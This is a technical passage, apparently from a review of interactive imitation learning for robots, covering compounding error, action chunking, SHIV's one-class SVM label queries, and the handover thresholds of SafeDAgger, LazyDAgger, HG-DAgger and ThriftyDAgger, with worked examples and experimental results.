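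The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, with supervisors trained by reinforcement learning. As rollouts got longer, the share of reward that the copy lost stayed the same for the walker and shrank slightly in the game. Even when that share is constant, the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Length also made little difference in a simplified test on text generation, though the results were less clear-cut. All of these supervisors were programs, which may be much easier for a network to copy than a person with a memory and changing habits.

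### Actions on a continuous scale

Counting disagreements makes sense for board-game moves or words in a text, but not for steering angles, because the policy's angle will almost never exactly equal the driver's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which a learner gets within about 1/n of the right action after n examples but still has a disagreement rate of ε = 1, which makes all the bounds above trivial. Rounding angles to the nearest degree makes agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can grow during the rollout.

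They therefore measure the size of the errors. Their main result concerns systems in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, with or without the supervisor in control. Even for these systems, they construct problems on which every smooth, deterministic policy can have an error that grows over T steps as 1.05^T times the error on the training states, up to a cap. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, because the difficulty comes from what the demonstrations leave out.

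A one-dimensional version gives the idea. Let x be the deviation from the supervisor's path and a the action, with

x(t+1) = ±ρ·x(t) + a(t), where ρ > 1

The learner knows ρ but can't infer the sign from the demonstrations, because the supervisor always kept x at zero. Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately a = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or by k − ρ. Whatever k is, one of these factors has an absolute value of at least ρ. For example, if ρ = 1.1 and k = −1.1, the deviation vanishes in one step when the sign is plus but grows by a factor of 2.2 per step when it is minus.

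Doing nothing would also fail in this version. It would work in the full construction, because the system settles by itself, but a policy that does nothing does not match the demonstrations in nearby states. A smooth policy that fits those states must destabilise one of two systems that look identical in the data.

Less simple policies can avoid exponential error growth. One that alternates between a = 1.1x and a = −1.1x cancels the deviation on one of its first two tries. So does a policy that remembers the effect of its last action, and random guessing eventually cancels it too. On the hard system, ordinary behaviour cloning produced worse rollouts as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it executed its actions in chunks of four or eight without looking at the state in between. With chunking,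 the error did not grow exponentially. Purely random commands outperformed every learned policy in the long run, a sign of how specially built the system is.

If a system is unstable without control, the error can grow as 2^T over a rollout of T steps, however the policy is designed and even if it has memory. The proof of this result requires a state with enough dimensions, about 30 for a rollout of 20 steps.

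Broad coverage of states keeps the error from exploding. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the supervisor's states are spread smoothly around its path, that the supervisor corrects deviations, and that the training error is small enough. Under these assumptions, plain behaviour cloning multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to T. Adding random noise to the supervisor's controls is one way to get this spread, so the result gives some theoretical support for the noise Laskey added on the cluttered shelf.

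The rate of growth also determines how much warning a threshold can give. An error that grows by 5% a step doubles about every 14 steps, so a threshold set at half the dangerous deviation leaves 14 steps to respond, and one set at a quarter leaves 28. If the error doubles at every step, the same two thresholds leave one step and two steps. Lowering the threshold then gains little time but still adds false alarms, so more varied demonstrations may help more.

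### Do robots execute long chunks because errors compound?

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before using a new camera image. A common explanation for why this helps is that it reduces compounding error, since a policy that decides every eighth step has only an eighth as many decisions to get wrong. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this against another explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, but many policies receive only the last one or two frames, so carrying out a longer sequence might help by keeping the policy on one plan.

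Their main test was a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. One scripted supervisor chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. A second version added pauses, hidden offsets and a varying number of alignment movements, so its next action depended on information missing from those two states. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

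With the first supervisor, the policy did best when it executed one action at a time, and success mostly fell as the action chunks got longer. With the second supervisor, and with a human one, chunks of intermediate length worked best. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human demonstrations. Only the demonstrations had changed, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations caused the difference. That comparison alone does not rule out compounding error, because different demonstrations may also cover different states.

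The researchers then tried to reduce compounding error directly with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when the supervisor should take over. Starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations, they picked a moment in each failed rollout, reset the simulator to it and recorded a correction from there. They ran three rounds of 40 corrections for each chunk length (1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions). If compounding error were the main reason long chunks help, the corrections should have helped short chunks most and moved the best chunk length towards 1.

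There was no noticeable shift for the supervisor with hidden habits, and a slight shift towards shorter chunks for the simpler one. The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but they did not stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg without inserting it, probably because they contained the same hidden habits as the original demonstrations.

Compounding error mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the simpler supervisor, the best chunk length was 4 instead of 1. The best length changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations.

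This is good evidence that compounding error is a minor reason to use long chunks on this task, but the corrections were tested only there. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks still helped on a different task with a supervisor that had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the earlier study had too little data or that discarding the supervisor's many failures made the remaining demonstrations depend on hidden information after all.

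Policies with a longer memory had much less need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the supervisor with hidden habits, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than 4 actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two frames executed 6 actions at a time and reached 90.6%. The gap is small, but the policy with the longer memory also reacts sooner when something moves.

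When the robot keeps aligning without ever finishing, only the duration is unusual, as with the stationary car, so a drift score would have little to detect. This differs from the worked example, in which a policy errs, leaves the states covered by the demonstrations and stays outside them. A supervisor who takes over and hesitates in the same way may also teach the robot to hesitate more.

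## SHIV: asking for labels only near or beyond the support boundary

SHIV (Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention) keeps DAgger's cycle of rollouts and retraining but reduces the labelling burden by requesting labels only in states that are unfamiliar or close to earlier mistakes. Laskey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2016, and Laskey devotes a chapter of his thesis to it.

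### A boundary around one class of examples

An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) learns to separate two classes, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Demonstrations supply only one class, the states the supervisor visited. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a one-class version in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. It looks for a simple region and limits the probability that a new example from the same source falls outside it to at most a chosen value. This is easier than estimating how common every state is, which, as Laskey notes, can require exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows.

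The one-class SVM treats each state x as a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where the inner product of two points is the similarity of the two states:

φ(x)·φ(x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²)

The kernel width σ sets how far apart two states can be and still count as similar. A large σ corresponds to a small γ in the decision function given earlier. Every state has a similarity of 1 to itself and a positive similarity to every other state. The mapped states therefore all lie at distance 1 from the origin, with less than a right angle between any two. The method looks for the plane that separates them from the origin by the widest margin:

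minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here n is the number of recorded states, w gives the plane's direction, and ρ/‖w‖ is its distance from the origin. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which state i falls on the wrong side of the plane. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty on that slack. It is also an upper bound on the share of training states left outside the boundary (Ling, 2019, *Reducing Supervisor Burden in DAgger by one class SVM*, teaching slides). With 1,000 recorded states and ν = 0.1, at most 100 can fall outside.

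Suppose three recorded frames show a car 0.5 metres left of the lane centre, at the centre, and 0.5 metres right of it. With ν = 0.1 the method can't discard any of them, since a tenth of three is less than one. For σ = 0.5, the solution puts a weight of ½ on each outer position and zero on the middle one, which lies inside the boundary anyway. The offset ρ is ½(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.568, so the decision function is

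g(x) = ½ exp(−2(x − 0.5)²) + ½ exp(−2(x + 0.5)²) − 0.568

| Distance from lane centre (metres) | g(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.033 |
| 1 | −0.259 |
| 2 | −0.562 |
| 3 | −0.568 |

Close to the data, the size of the score roughly indicates the distance to the boundary. Farther out the score flattens, so it is nearly the same for a car two metres off-centre as for one three metres off. This doesn't affect SHIV, which uses only the score's sign, but it would be a problem for a method that had to steer back by following the score.

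The kernel width σ can determine whether a state counts as inside the support boundary. With σ = 0.1, a car 0.25 metres from the centre scores about −0.30 and counts as outside, although it is halfway between two recorded positions. With σ = 0.5, the same car scores +0.036 and counts as inside.

### Why SHIV fits two estimators

A policy can also fail on states well inside its training data. If a linear policy takes the same sharp bend wrongly on every lap, the training data already includes states from that bend, so a boundary around all the training states would never flag it. Inconsistent labels can also cause failures inside the boundary.

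SHIV therefore sorts the training states after each round of training. A state counts as well predicted if the policy's action differs from the supervisor's by no more than a tolerance ε, and as badly predicted otherwise. For a fixed set of actions ε is zero, so any disagreement counts. SHIV then fits one one-class SVM to the well-predicted states and another to the badly predicted ones, and applies this rule to each new state:

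- No label if g_good(x) > 0 and g_bad(x) < 0.
- Request a label in every other case.

Laskey describes the effect as carving holes in the trusted region around past errors. In this report's terms, g_good gives a drift score and g_bad gives a crude risk score.

He set ν to 0.1 for the well-predicted states and 0.001 for the badly predicted ones. Both settings make SHIV more likely to request labels, because up to a tenth of the well-predicted training states can fall outside the trusted region, while the region around past errors includes nearly all of the badly predicted ones. SHIV will therefore probably keep requesting some labels even when the policy visits the same states as the supervisor.

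With continuous actions, the choice of ε matters more. In a grasping experiment, Laskey set it to the median of the policy's errors, which puts half of the training states in the badly predicted group. If each round recomputes the median, that stays true however accurate the policy becomes. The rule also doesn't measure whether another label would help. A linear policy that isn't flexible enough to take the bend will keep failing there, and the supervisor will keep getting requests for labels there.

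### What crossing the boundary does

A round of SHIV follows the DAgger loop, except that it refits the two estimators after training the policy and uses the decision rule to pick which visited states the supervisor must label.

When the policy crosses the boundary, SHIV only requests a label, and the rollout continues. Laskey leaves the policy in control because a supervisor who steered would change which states the policy visits, which can make the final policy worse, and would have to be available at all times.

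Leaving the policy in control can require more labels than stopping it. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate and no recovery, SHIV with an accurate boundary would request about 37 labels per 100-step rollout. Many would be nearly identical, because the estimators change only between rounds. Ending the rollout after 5 steps outside the boundary would reduce the number to about 3, but it would also lose any labels that showed how to return from farther out.

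Kim and Pineau, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, had made the opposite choice in 2013. Their algorithm, MMD-IL, lets the supervisor act during the rollout. Its drift score compares a state s with a set of recorded states D. With the kernel above, its square is

MMD² = 1 − 2 × (average similarity of s to the states in D) + (average similarity among the states in D)

Only the middle term depends on s, so for a fixed dataset the score rises as the state becomes less similar, on average, to the data. When the score exceeds a threshold, the algorithm asks the supervisor for an action. If that action differs from the policy's by more than a second threshold, the supervisor takes over for that one step, and the robot carries out the supervisor's action and stores the example. Otherwise, it carries out the policy's action.

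MMD-IL also trains a separate policy on each round's new data. At every step it uses the policy whose training data most resemble the current state. Comparing a state with all the stored examples takes time proportional to their number, which Kim and Pineau accept because demonstrations are usually scarcer than computing power.

Kim and Pineau tested MMD-IL on a simulated car that had to speed up from 2 to 7 metres per second and hold that speed. After one round, MMD-IL came close to the supervisor's reward. DAgger did poorly, and its policies reached speeds above 16 metres per second, which a competent driver would never reach in this task. Kim and Pineau acknowledge that DAgger's single policy may have been too simple for the whole task, which may explain part of the difference.

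The supervisor in that test was a program, which can answer within a time step. A person could hardly keep up with several steps a second. SHIV's labels can be supplied later, and it produces a single policy, but it can't prevent the mistake from happening.

### How many labels it saved

Laskey compared SHIV with DAgger in a driving simulator whose tracks were random polygons with five to seven sides. The car moved at constant speed and could steer 15 degrees left, 15 degrees right or straight ahead. The policy was a linear classifier whose input was about 27,900 numbers describing the directions of edges in an overhead image of the track. The supervisor was a search program that planned only a limited time ahead and itself left the track an average of 5.4 times per lap.

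After two demonstration laps, each algorithm ran for six rounds on 40 tracks. SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to come close to the supervisor's performance. Whenever the car drove off, the simulator put it back in the centre of the track nearby, so the policy never got stuck for long and fewer labels came from positions it couldn't recover from.

In a second test, a person used a game controller to teach a simulated arm to grasp an object without pushing others off a table. The state had 22 numbers: the positions and angles of six objects, three joint angles, and how far the gripper had closed. Teaching began with one demonstration and continued until the policy completed a rollout without error. Over eight trials, SHIV reached the same performance as DAgger with 64% fewer labels. The target's starting position had a standard deviation of just 3% of the table's width, so the policy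 had only a small region to learn.

The third task was surgical needle insertion with a physical robot, with a state described by 16 numbers. Laskey includes it in his overall claim of up to 70% fewer queries, but the thesis gives no separate result for it.

DAgger is an easy baseline to beat on label count because it labels every frame, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Labelling every third frame would cut the count by two thirds, perhaps with little loss in performance. Laskey did not compare SHIV's final performance with that of a simple rule like this, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in labels comes from choosing the right states and how much from asking less often.

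The kernel width also affects the saving. Laskey repeated the driving test with six values of σ for the well-predicted states:

| Kernel width σ | Crashes | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 |

At a width of σ = 1, SHIV treats almost every state as new and behaves like DAgger. At σ = 350, it misses so many new states that crashes more than double. Widths from 150 to 250 work about equally well, which Laskey takes as a sign that SHIV is robust to the exact choice. But the right range differs from task to task and has to be found first. The grasping experiment, for example, used a width of 6. Laskey chose the widths with a grid search that ran SHIV for three rounds. The extra labels take no human effort when the supervisor is a program, but a human supervisor might have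 to provide them for every width tried.

### Confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliar states

SHIV uses the training data to decide whether to ask for a label, while many older methods use the policy's own confidence. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from the line that separates two actions. If such a classifier has learned to steer left when the car is right of centre, its confidence in steering left keeps rising as the car moves farther right, even in a car park where steering left is wrong.

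Another common method is to train several policies on different parts of the data and request a label when they disagree. If the parts overlap heavily, the policies may extrapolate the same way and agree on a mistake. Each new policy also visits different states from the last, so a measure that worked on the old states may fail on the new ones.

Laskey tested these methods on 50 tracks, using the first rollout after the demonstrations. He counted how many of the truly risky states each method classified as safe. SHIV and the plain one-class SVM missed far fewer than confidence, a committee of three linear classifiers, or the MMD score. SHIV's error rate was about half that of the MMD score. SHIV also missed fewer risky states than the plain one-class SVM, which supports using a second estimator.

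The comparison counts misses but not false alarms, so a method that flagged every state would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that SHIV makes the best use of a fixed number of labels. The committee was also weak, since each member trained on 80% of the same two laps. Networks with different random starting weights, like those behind Kelly and colleagues' doubt score, can disagree more outside their training data.

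### Can people supply the labels?

All of this assumes that the supervisor gives the correct action when asked. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested that assumption in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* with ten Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the algorithms. The students taught a robot arm to push into a group of four objects until at least one was 10 centimetres or more from all the others. The policy was a deep network that took images of the table from an overhead camera as input.

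Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. For one policy, they then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they corrected 40 rollouts of the learned policy in two rounds of 20. They made these corrections by watching a half-speed video and using a mouse to show what the robot should have done. The design was counterbalanced, so presumably half of the students used each method first. The researchers tested every policy from 30 new starting positions. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%.

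The corrected policies also had larger errors on held-out examples from their own data, at 3.4 millimetres instead of 2.1 in extending the arm and 0.014 radians instead of 0.009 in rotating it. One plausible reason is that the corrections were harder to learn, because the learned policy led the robot into awkward positions where it had to back up or change direction sharply. Another is that the students' labels were unreliable.

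A follow-up provides evidence that the labels were unreliable. Five of the students steered the arm through five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. In a straight-line fit, the labels would therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in the original extension commands. The students were labelling their own demonstrations, so the mismatch can't be explained by a bad policy putting the arm in awkward positions.

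Laskey attributes the mismatch to the same lack of feedback that Kelly and colleagues describe. Without feedback, a person can choose the right direction but badly misjudge the size of the movement.

More data would help if the mistakes were random. In the grid worlds described earlier, Laskey and colleagues also replaced labels at random with a probability of 0.3, and both training methods still reached the supervisor's performance, though more slowly. But people's mistakes may be systematic. If everyone underestimates large movements, for example, averaging more labels won't remove the error.

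Even perfect labels on the policy's own states can make the policy worse if it is too simple to fit them. In another simulation, a point had to move to a target, and its mass rose from 1 to 4 in a region beyond the target. The supervisor never entered that region, and a linear policy trained on the supervisor's demonstrations learned the task. DAgger's policies overshot into the heavy region, where the right response was different. A single linear policy could not fit both regions, so DAgger failed to reach the supervisor's performance. SHIV would probably ask for labels in the heavy region too, because it lies outside the demonstrations.

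The study with the students tested DAgger, with corrections for every state, rather than SHIV. SHIV might do better because people would have more time for each label, or worse because the familiar states it skips are probably the ones people label most reliably. The grasping experiment is mildly encouraging because human labels were good enough there, but it used a simulated arm and a narrow task.

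The study tested ten people using one interface for one task, so it also does not show that all human corrections are poor. The mouse and the half-speed video may account for part of the gap. Someone who takes control of the robot sees the effect of each command, so the result provides little evidence about corrections given during a handover. It is a better reason to let people steer than to ignore the states in which the policy fails.

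### Images and the cost of a fixed similarity

Laskey names the choice of kernel width and the computing time as SHIV's main limits. The time to fit a one-class SVM grows roughly with the square of the number of examples in practice, and with the cube in the worst case. He reports no failure on images, and the driving test worked on image features. But those images were clean overhead drawings of a track, and SHIV compared edge directions instead of raw pixels.

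Camera images are likely to be harder, because the kernel weights every input number equally. In a colour image of 125 by 125 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by 0.02 moves it a distance of 4.3. An object that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each value by 0.2 moves it only 3.5. A passing cloud can therefore look more novel than a child on the road. Edge features remove this problem, since an even change in brightness doesn't move the edges, but new shadows or leaves on the road would still add edges all over the image.

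A wider kernel would make the score insensitive to both the cloud and the child. The score needs a similarity measure that gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for the task. Lee and colleagues kept the one-class SVM, but later work has mostly used scores computed by neural networks, such as random network distillation, which uses a network's prediction error as a sign of novelty.

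## Handing control to a person at a novelty or risk threshold

A handover lets the supervisor rescue a rollout in progress, and the supervisor's actions also serve as training data. But it requires deciding when to call the supervisor and when to give control back, which SHIV doesn't require because it only requests labels.

### Predicting a disagreement

An obvious moment for a handover is when the policy and the supervisor would act differently. Checking this directly would mean asking the supervisor at every step, which is the cost that the designer wants to avoid. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict the disagreement instead, and called the method SafeDAgger. They define the disagreement in a state s as

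ε(s) = (policy's steering angle − supervisor's steering angle)²

A state counts as unsafe if ε(s) exceeds 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold because it marked roughly 20% of the initial training examples as unsafe. The second network is a classifier that uses the policy network's internal summary of the camera image to predict whether the state is safe. If it predicts "unsafe", the supervisor drives, and only those steps enter the training data.

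The SafeDAgger experiments used TORCS, a racing simulator, with a supervisor program that knew the position of every car. A policy trained only by behaviour cloning drove without fault as long as the classifier could hand control to the supervisor, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove without fault on its own.

DAgger learned more slowly in the same test, although both methods trained on the same number of new examples. Zhang and Cho drew DAgger's examples at random from up to 390,000 visited states per round. This comparison suggests that choosing the right states helps, beyond asking less often. However, SafeDAgger's supervisor also drove during the rollouts, which changed the states that came up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing states.

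The classifier initially learns only from states the supervisor visited, so its predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where a handover may matter most.

### Why one threshold makes control flicker

SafeDAgger switches control between the policy and the supervisor at each step, using the same threshold to take control from the policy and to return it. Once the supervisor has brought the score just below the threshold, the policy gets control back in almost the same situation it couldn't handle a moment earlier.

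Suppose the difference between the two steering angles grows by 1 degree per step while the policy steers and shrinks by 1 degree per step while the supervisor steers. The supervisor takes over when the difference exceeds 5 degrees. With one threshold, the policy regains control as soon as the difference is back to 5 degrees. With two, it regains control only when the difference is below 2 degrees.

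| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold: difference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| In control | P | P | S | P | S | P | S | P | S | P | S | P |
| Two thresholds: difference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| In control | P | P | S | S | S | S | S | P | P | P | P | P |

The supervisor steers for 5 of the 12 steps in both versions, but control changes hands ten times with one threshold and twice with two. *LazyDAgger* measures the supervisor's burden as

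burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of supervisor actions)

where L is the time lost in each switch, in steps. If L is 4, the burden is 45 steps with one threshold and 13 with two.

LazyDAgger therefore hands control to the supervisor at one threshold and returns it to the policy at a lower one. Engineers call the gap a hysteresis band, and a thermostat uses one to avoid turning the boiler on and off every few seconds. While the supervisor steers, LazyDAgger can measure the actual difference between the supervisor's action and the policy's, so it uses that instead of the classifier to decide when to return control. It also adds noise to the supervisor's actions, as Laskey had done during demonstrations.

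In the three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger matched DAgger's performance with 88% fewer supervisor actions. It needed 60% fewer switches of control than SafeDAgger on average (79%, 56% and 46% fewer in the individual tasks), but its interventions were longer. In one task its burden on the supervisor was lower than SafeDAgger's no matter how many steps a switch counted as. In the other two it was lower only if a switch counted as more than 4.3 and 7.6 steps, respectively.

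In a further test, a real robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, while a person supplied corrections by clicking on an image. Over ten trials each, SafeDAgger's rule produced 2 successes with 53 switches and 34 supervisor actions, and LazyDAgger's produced 8 successes with 21 switches and 43 supervisor actions. The two thresholds had the same value in this experiment, so the gap between them can't explain the improvement. The difference was that SafeDAgger relied on the classifier to decide when to return control, which often ended a correction too early.

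Someone still has to choose the thresholds. For the locomotion tasks, the researchers started with the value that marked 20% of the data as unsafe and adjusted it by hand. Each new value required another training run, and if the supervisor were a person, they would have to do another round of teaching each time.

### Learning a threshold from a person's interventions

Kelly and colleagues had already tried to get a threshold from the supervisor's behaviour. In their method, HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the supervisor watches the policy drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and presses a button to hand control back. Only the supervisor's actions during these interventions become new training data. The supervisor has full control while steering, which avoids the confusion of a shared wheel that responds only some of the time.

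At each takeover, the system records the policy's doubt, the spread in the outputs of an ensemble of networks. If v₁ is the variance of their steering angles and v₂ the variance of their speeds, then

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

For N takeovers with doubts d₁, d₂, …, d_N in order of time, the threshold is the average over the last quarter:

τ = (4/N) × (sum of dᵢ for i from 3N/4 + 1 to N)

If there are 40 takeovers, τ is the average over the last ten. Kelly and colleagues ignore the earlier takeovers because the policies at that stage were less like the final policy.

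They used τ to predict where the finished policy would drive badly, not to trigger handovers. In simulation it predicted this fairly well. Rollouts that started with a doubt below τ had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures for those that started above it. But the starting positions covered a band 12 metres wide, on a road with two 3-metre lanes. Many of the high-doubt starts were therefore probably off the road already, which would have made the prediction easier.

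As a trigger, τ would also tend to hand over control late. It is the average doubt at which a person chose to intervene. Unless a few extreme values skew that average, about half of the interventions happened at a lower doubt, when an automatic handover at τ would not yet have begun.

HG-DAgger's larger drawback is that the person has to watch all the time, even when the policy needs no help. This becomes impractical with several robots.

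### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) returned to letting the robot call the person, but they replaced the predicted disagreement with a drift score and a risk score. They argued that a disagreement of the same size can matter a great deal or not at all. A gripper 5 millimetres off course in open space does no harm, but one 5 millimetres off when it closes may miss the object.

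The drift score, called novelty, comes from five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the supervisor's data, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. Novelty is the variance of each component of the action across the five networks, averaged over the components. If the networks propose sideways movements of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres but agree on the other four components, the variances are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and novelty is 0.4. Averaging can therefore understate a strong disagreement about a single movement.

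The risk score estimates whether the policy will finish the task. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of reaching the goal after action a in state s, with a slight discount for time. Then

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

A separate network learns Q from recorded steps. For a goal state, its training target is 1. For any other state the target is

γ × Q(s′, π(s′)), with γ = 0.9999

where s′ is the next state. The network thus learns from its own estimate one step later, and information about success spreads backwards from the goal. A state from which the policy is certain to succeed in 100 steps should get a value of about 0.99. The policy also runs alone in regular test rollouts, so that the data include its failures.

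The estimate is more useful for ranking states than as a literal probability. Suppose the robot is jammed and the next state is the same as the current one. The only consistent value is Q = 0, but if the network estimates 0.8, its training target is 0.79992, so training on that step alone would correct the error extremely slowly. Hoque and colleagues note that the estimate only needs to separate risky states from the rest. In their examples, it flagged a ring wedged against the side of a cylinder.

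That ring comes from their main task, in which a robot arm has to pick up a ring and thread it over a fixed cylinder. Just before the end of every successful demonstration, the ring hovers above the cylinder. All five networks have seen this many times and largely agree, so novelty might be 0.01 against a threshold of 0.05. But if the ring is slightly off-centre, the policy may often wedge it, and the risk might be 0.55 against a threshold of 0.42. A drift score alone would leave the policy in control at this bottleneck, while the risk score calls the person. (These values are invented.)

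The system hands control to a person when either the novelty score or the risk score exceeds its threshold. In a novel state, the system ignores the risk estimate because the network that produces it has no relevant data there either. Control returns to the policy only when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

### From a switching rate to thresholds

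The designer doesn't set these thresholds directly but chooses α, the desired share of steps at which the robot calls for help. The experiments used 1%. ThriftyDAgger then computes the thresholds from recorded data:

- The takeover threshold for risk is the value that a share α of the policy's previously visited states exceed, known as the (1 − α) quantile. The takeover threshold for novelty follows the same rule.
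- The return threshold for risk is the median over those states.
- The return threshold for disagreement is the average difference between the policy's and the supervisor's actions in states the supervisor visited.

Suppose the policy has visited 1,000 states and α is 1%. If the 990th state, ranked from lowest to highest risk, has a risk of 0.42, the takeover threshold is 0.42 and ten states exceed it. If the median risk is 0.15, the person keeps control until the risk falls below 0.15 and the two actions are close. The system recomputes the takeover thresholds after every training rollout. If the policy improves and the 990th value drops to 0.20, a state with a risk of 0.30 will trigger a handover that it would not have triggered before.

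The budget applies to each score separately. If the ten riskiest states and the ten most novel states don't overlap, 20 of the 1,000 states qualify, which is twice the budget. Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, or 1.94% together. Giving each score half of α would be a simple correction.

There can be fewer handovers than qualifying states, because one jam can produce ten risky states in a row but the person takes over at the first. In training on the ring task, 84 handovers occurred in 10,000 steps, or 0.8% of all steps and 1.4% of the steps under the policy's control.

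### Results on rings, blocks and cables

For the ring task, each interactive method started with 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps while a person gave corrections through a keyboard. Hoque and colleagues also tested versions of ThriftyDAgger that used only the novelty score or only the risk score.

| Method | Handovers in training | Person's steps in training | Success without help | Success with help |
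|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24% | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as the interventions a knowledgeable person would choose. The table only partly supports this, because ThriftyDAgger collected almost two and a half times as many new labels as HG-DAgger, and some of its lead may come from the extra data. The amount of data can't explain the whole lead, though, since the risk-only version collected far more labels than the novelty-only version and did no better when running without human help.

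The small number of handovers also hides a lot of work. The person steered for 42% of the training steps, or about 49 steps per handover. If each handover costs H extra steps for the two switches, ThriftyDAgger has a lower burden than HG-DAgger when

84H + 4,153 < 124H + 1,705

This requires H to be more than about 61 steps. The calculation somewhat favors HG-DAgger, because it leaves out the time its supervisor spends watching. ThriftyDAgger produces a better policy than LazyDAgger, but its burden is higher whatever the value of H, because LazyDAgger had slightly fewer handovers and far fewer supervisor steps.

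Help at execution time was not free either. To reach 20 successes out of 20, the person steered for a fifth of the steps.

In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52% of the time without help and HG-DAgger 56%. The novelty-only version succeeded 31% of the time and the risk-only version 8%, so removing the novelty score lowered success more than removing the risk score.

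The physical test used a surgical robot to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, with camera images as input. Behaviour cloning failed in all 15 trials. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, and both succeeded every time with help. The comparison is fairer this time because the person provided similar amounts of new data, 347 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger, but a difference of two trials could easily be chance.

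### One person and three robots

The case for letting robots call for help is stronger when one person supervises several of them. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task. When using methods in which the robots call for help, participants played a card-matching game until they heard a chime, helped whichever robots were waiting, and then returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing. Each participant used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

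| Method | Rings placed | Handovers | Person's steps | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | did not play |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

Participants placed 80% more rings and found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger's repeated help requests in very similar situations annoyed them, and they found it cumbersome to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger.

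This is the best evidence for ThriftyDAgger, because the method had more successes and took less of the person's time. Even so, participants steered for about half of the 350 steps. At that rate, six robots would take up all of one person's time.

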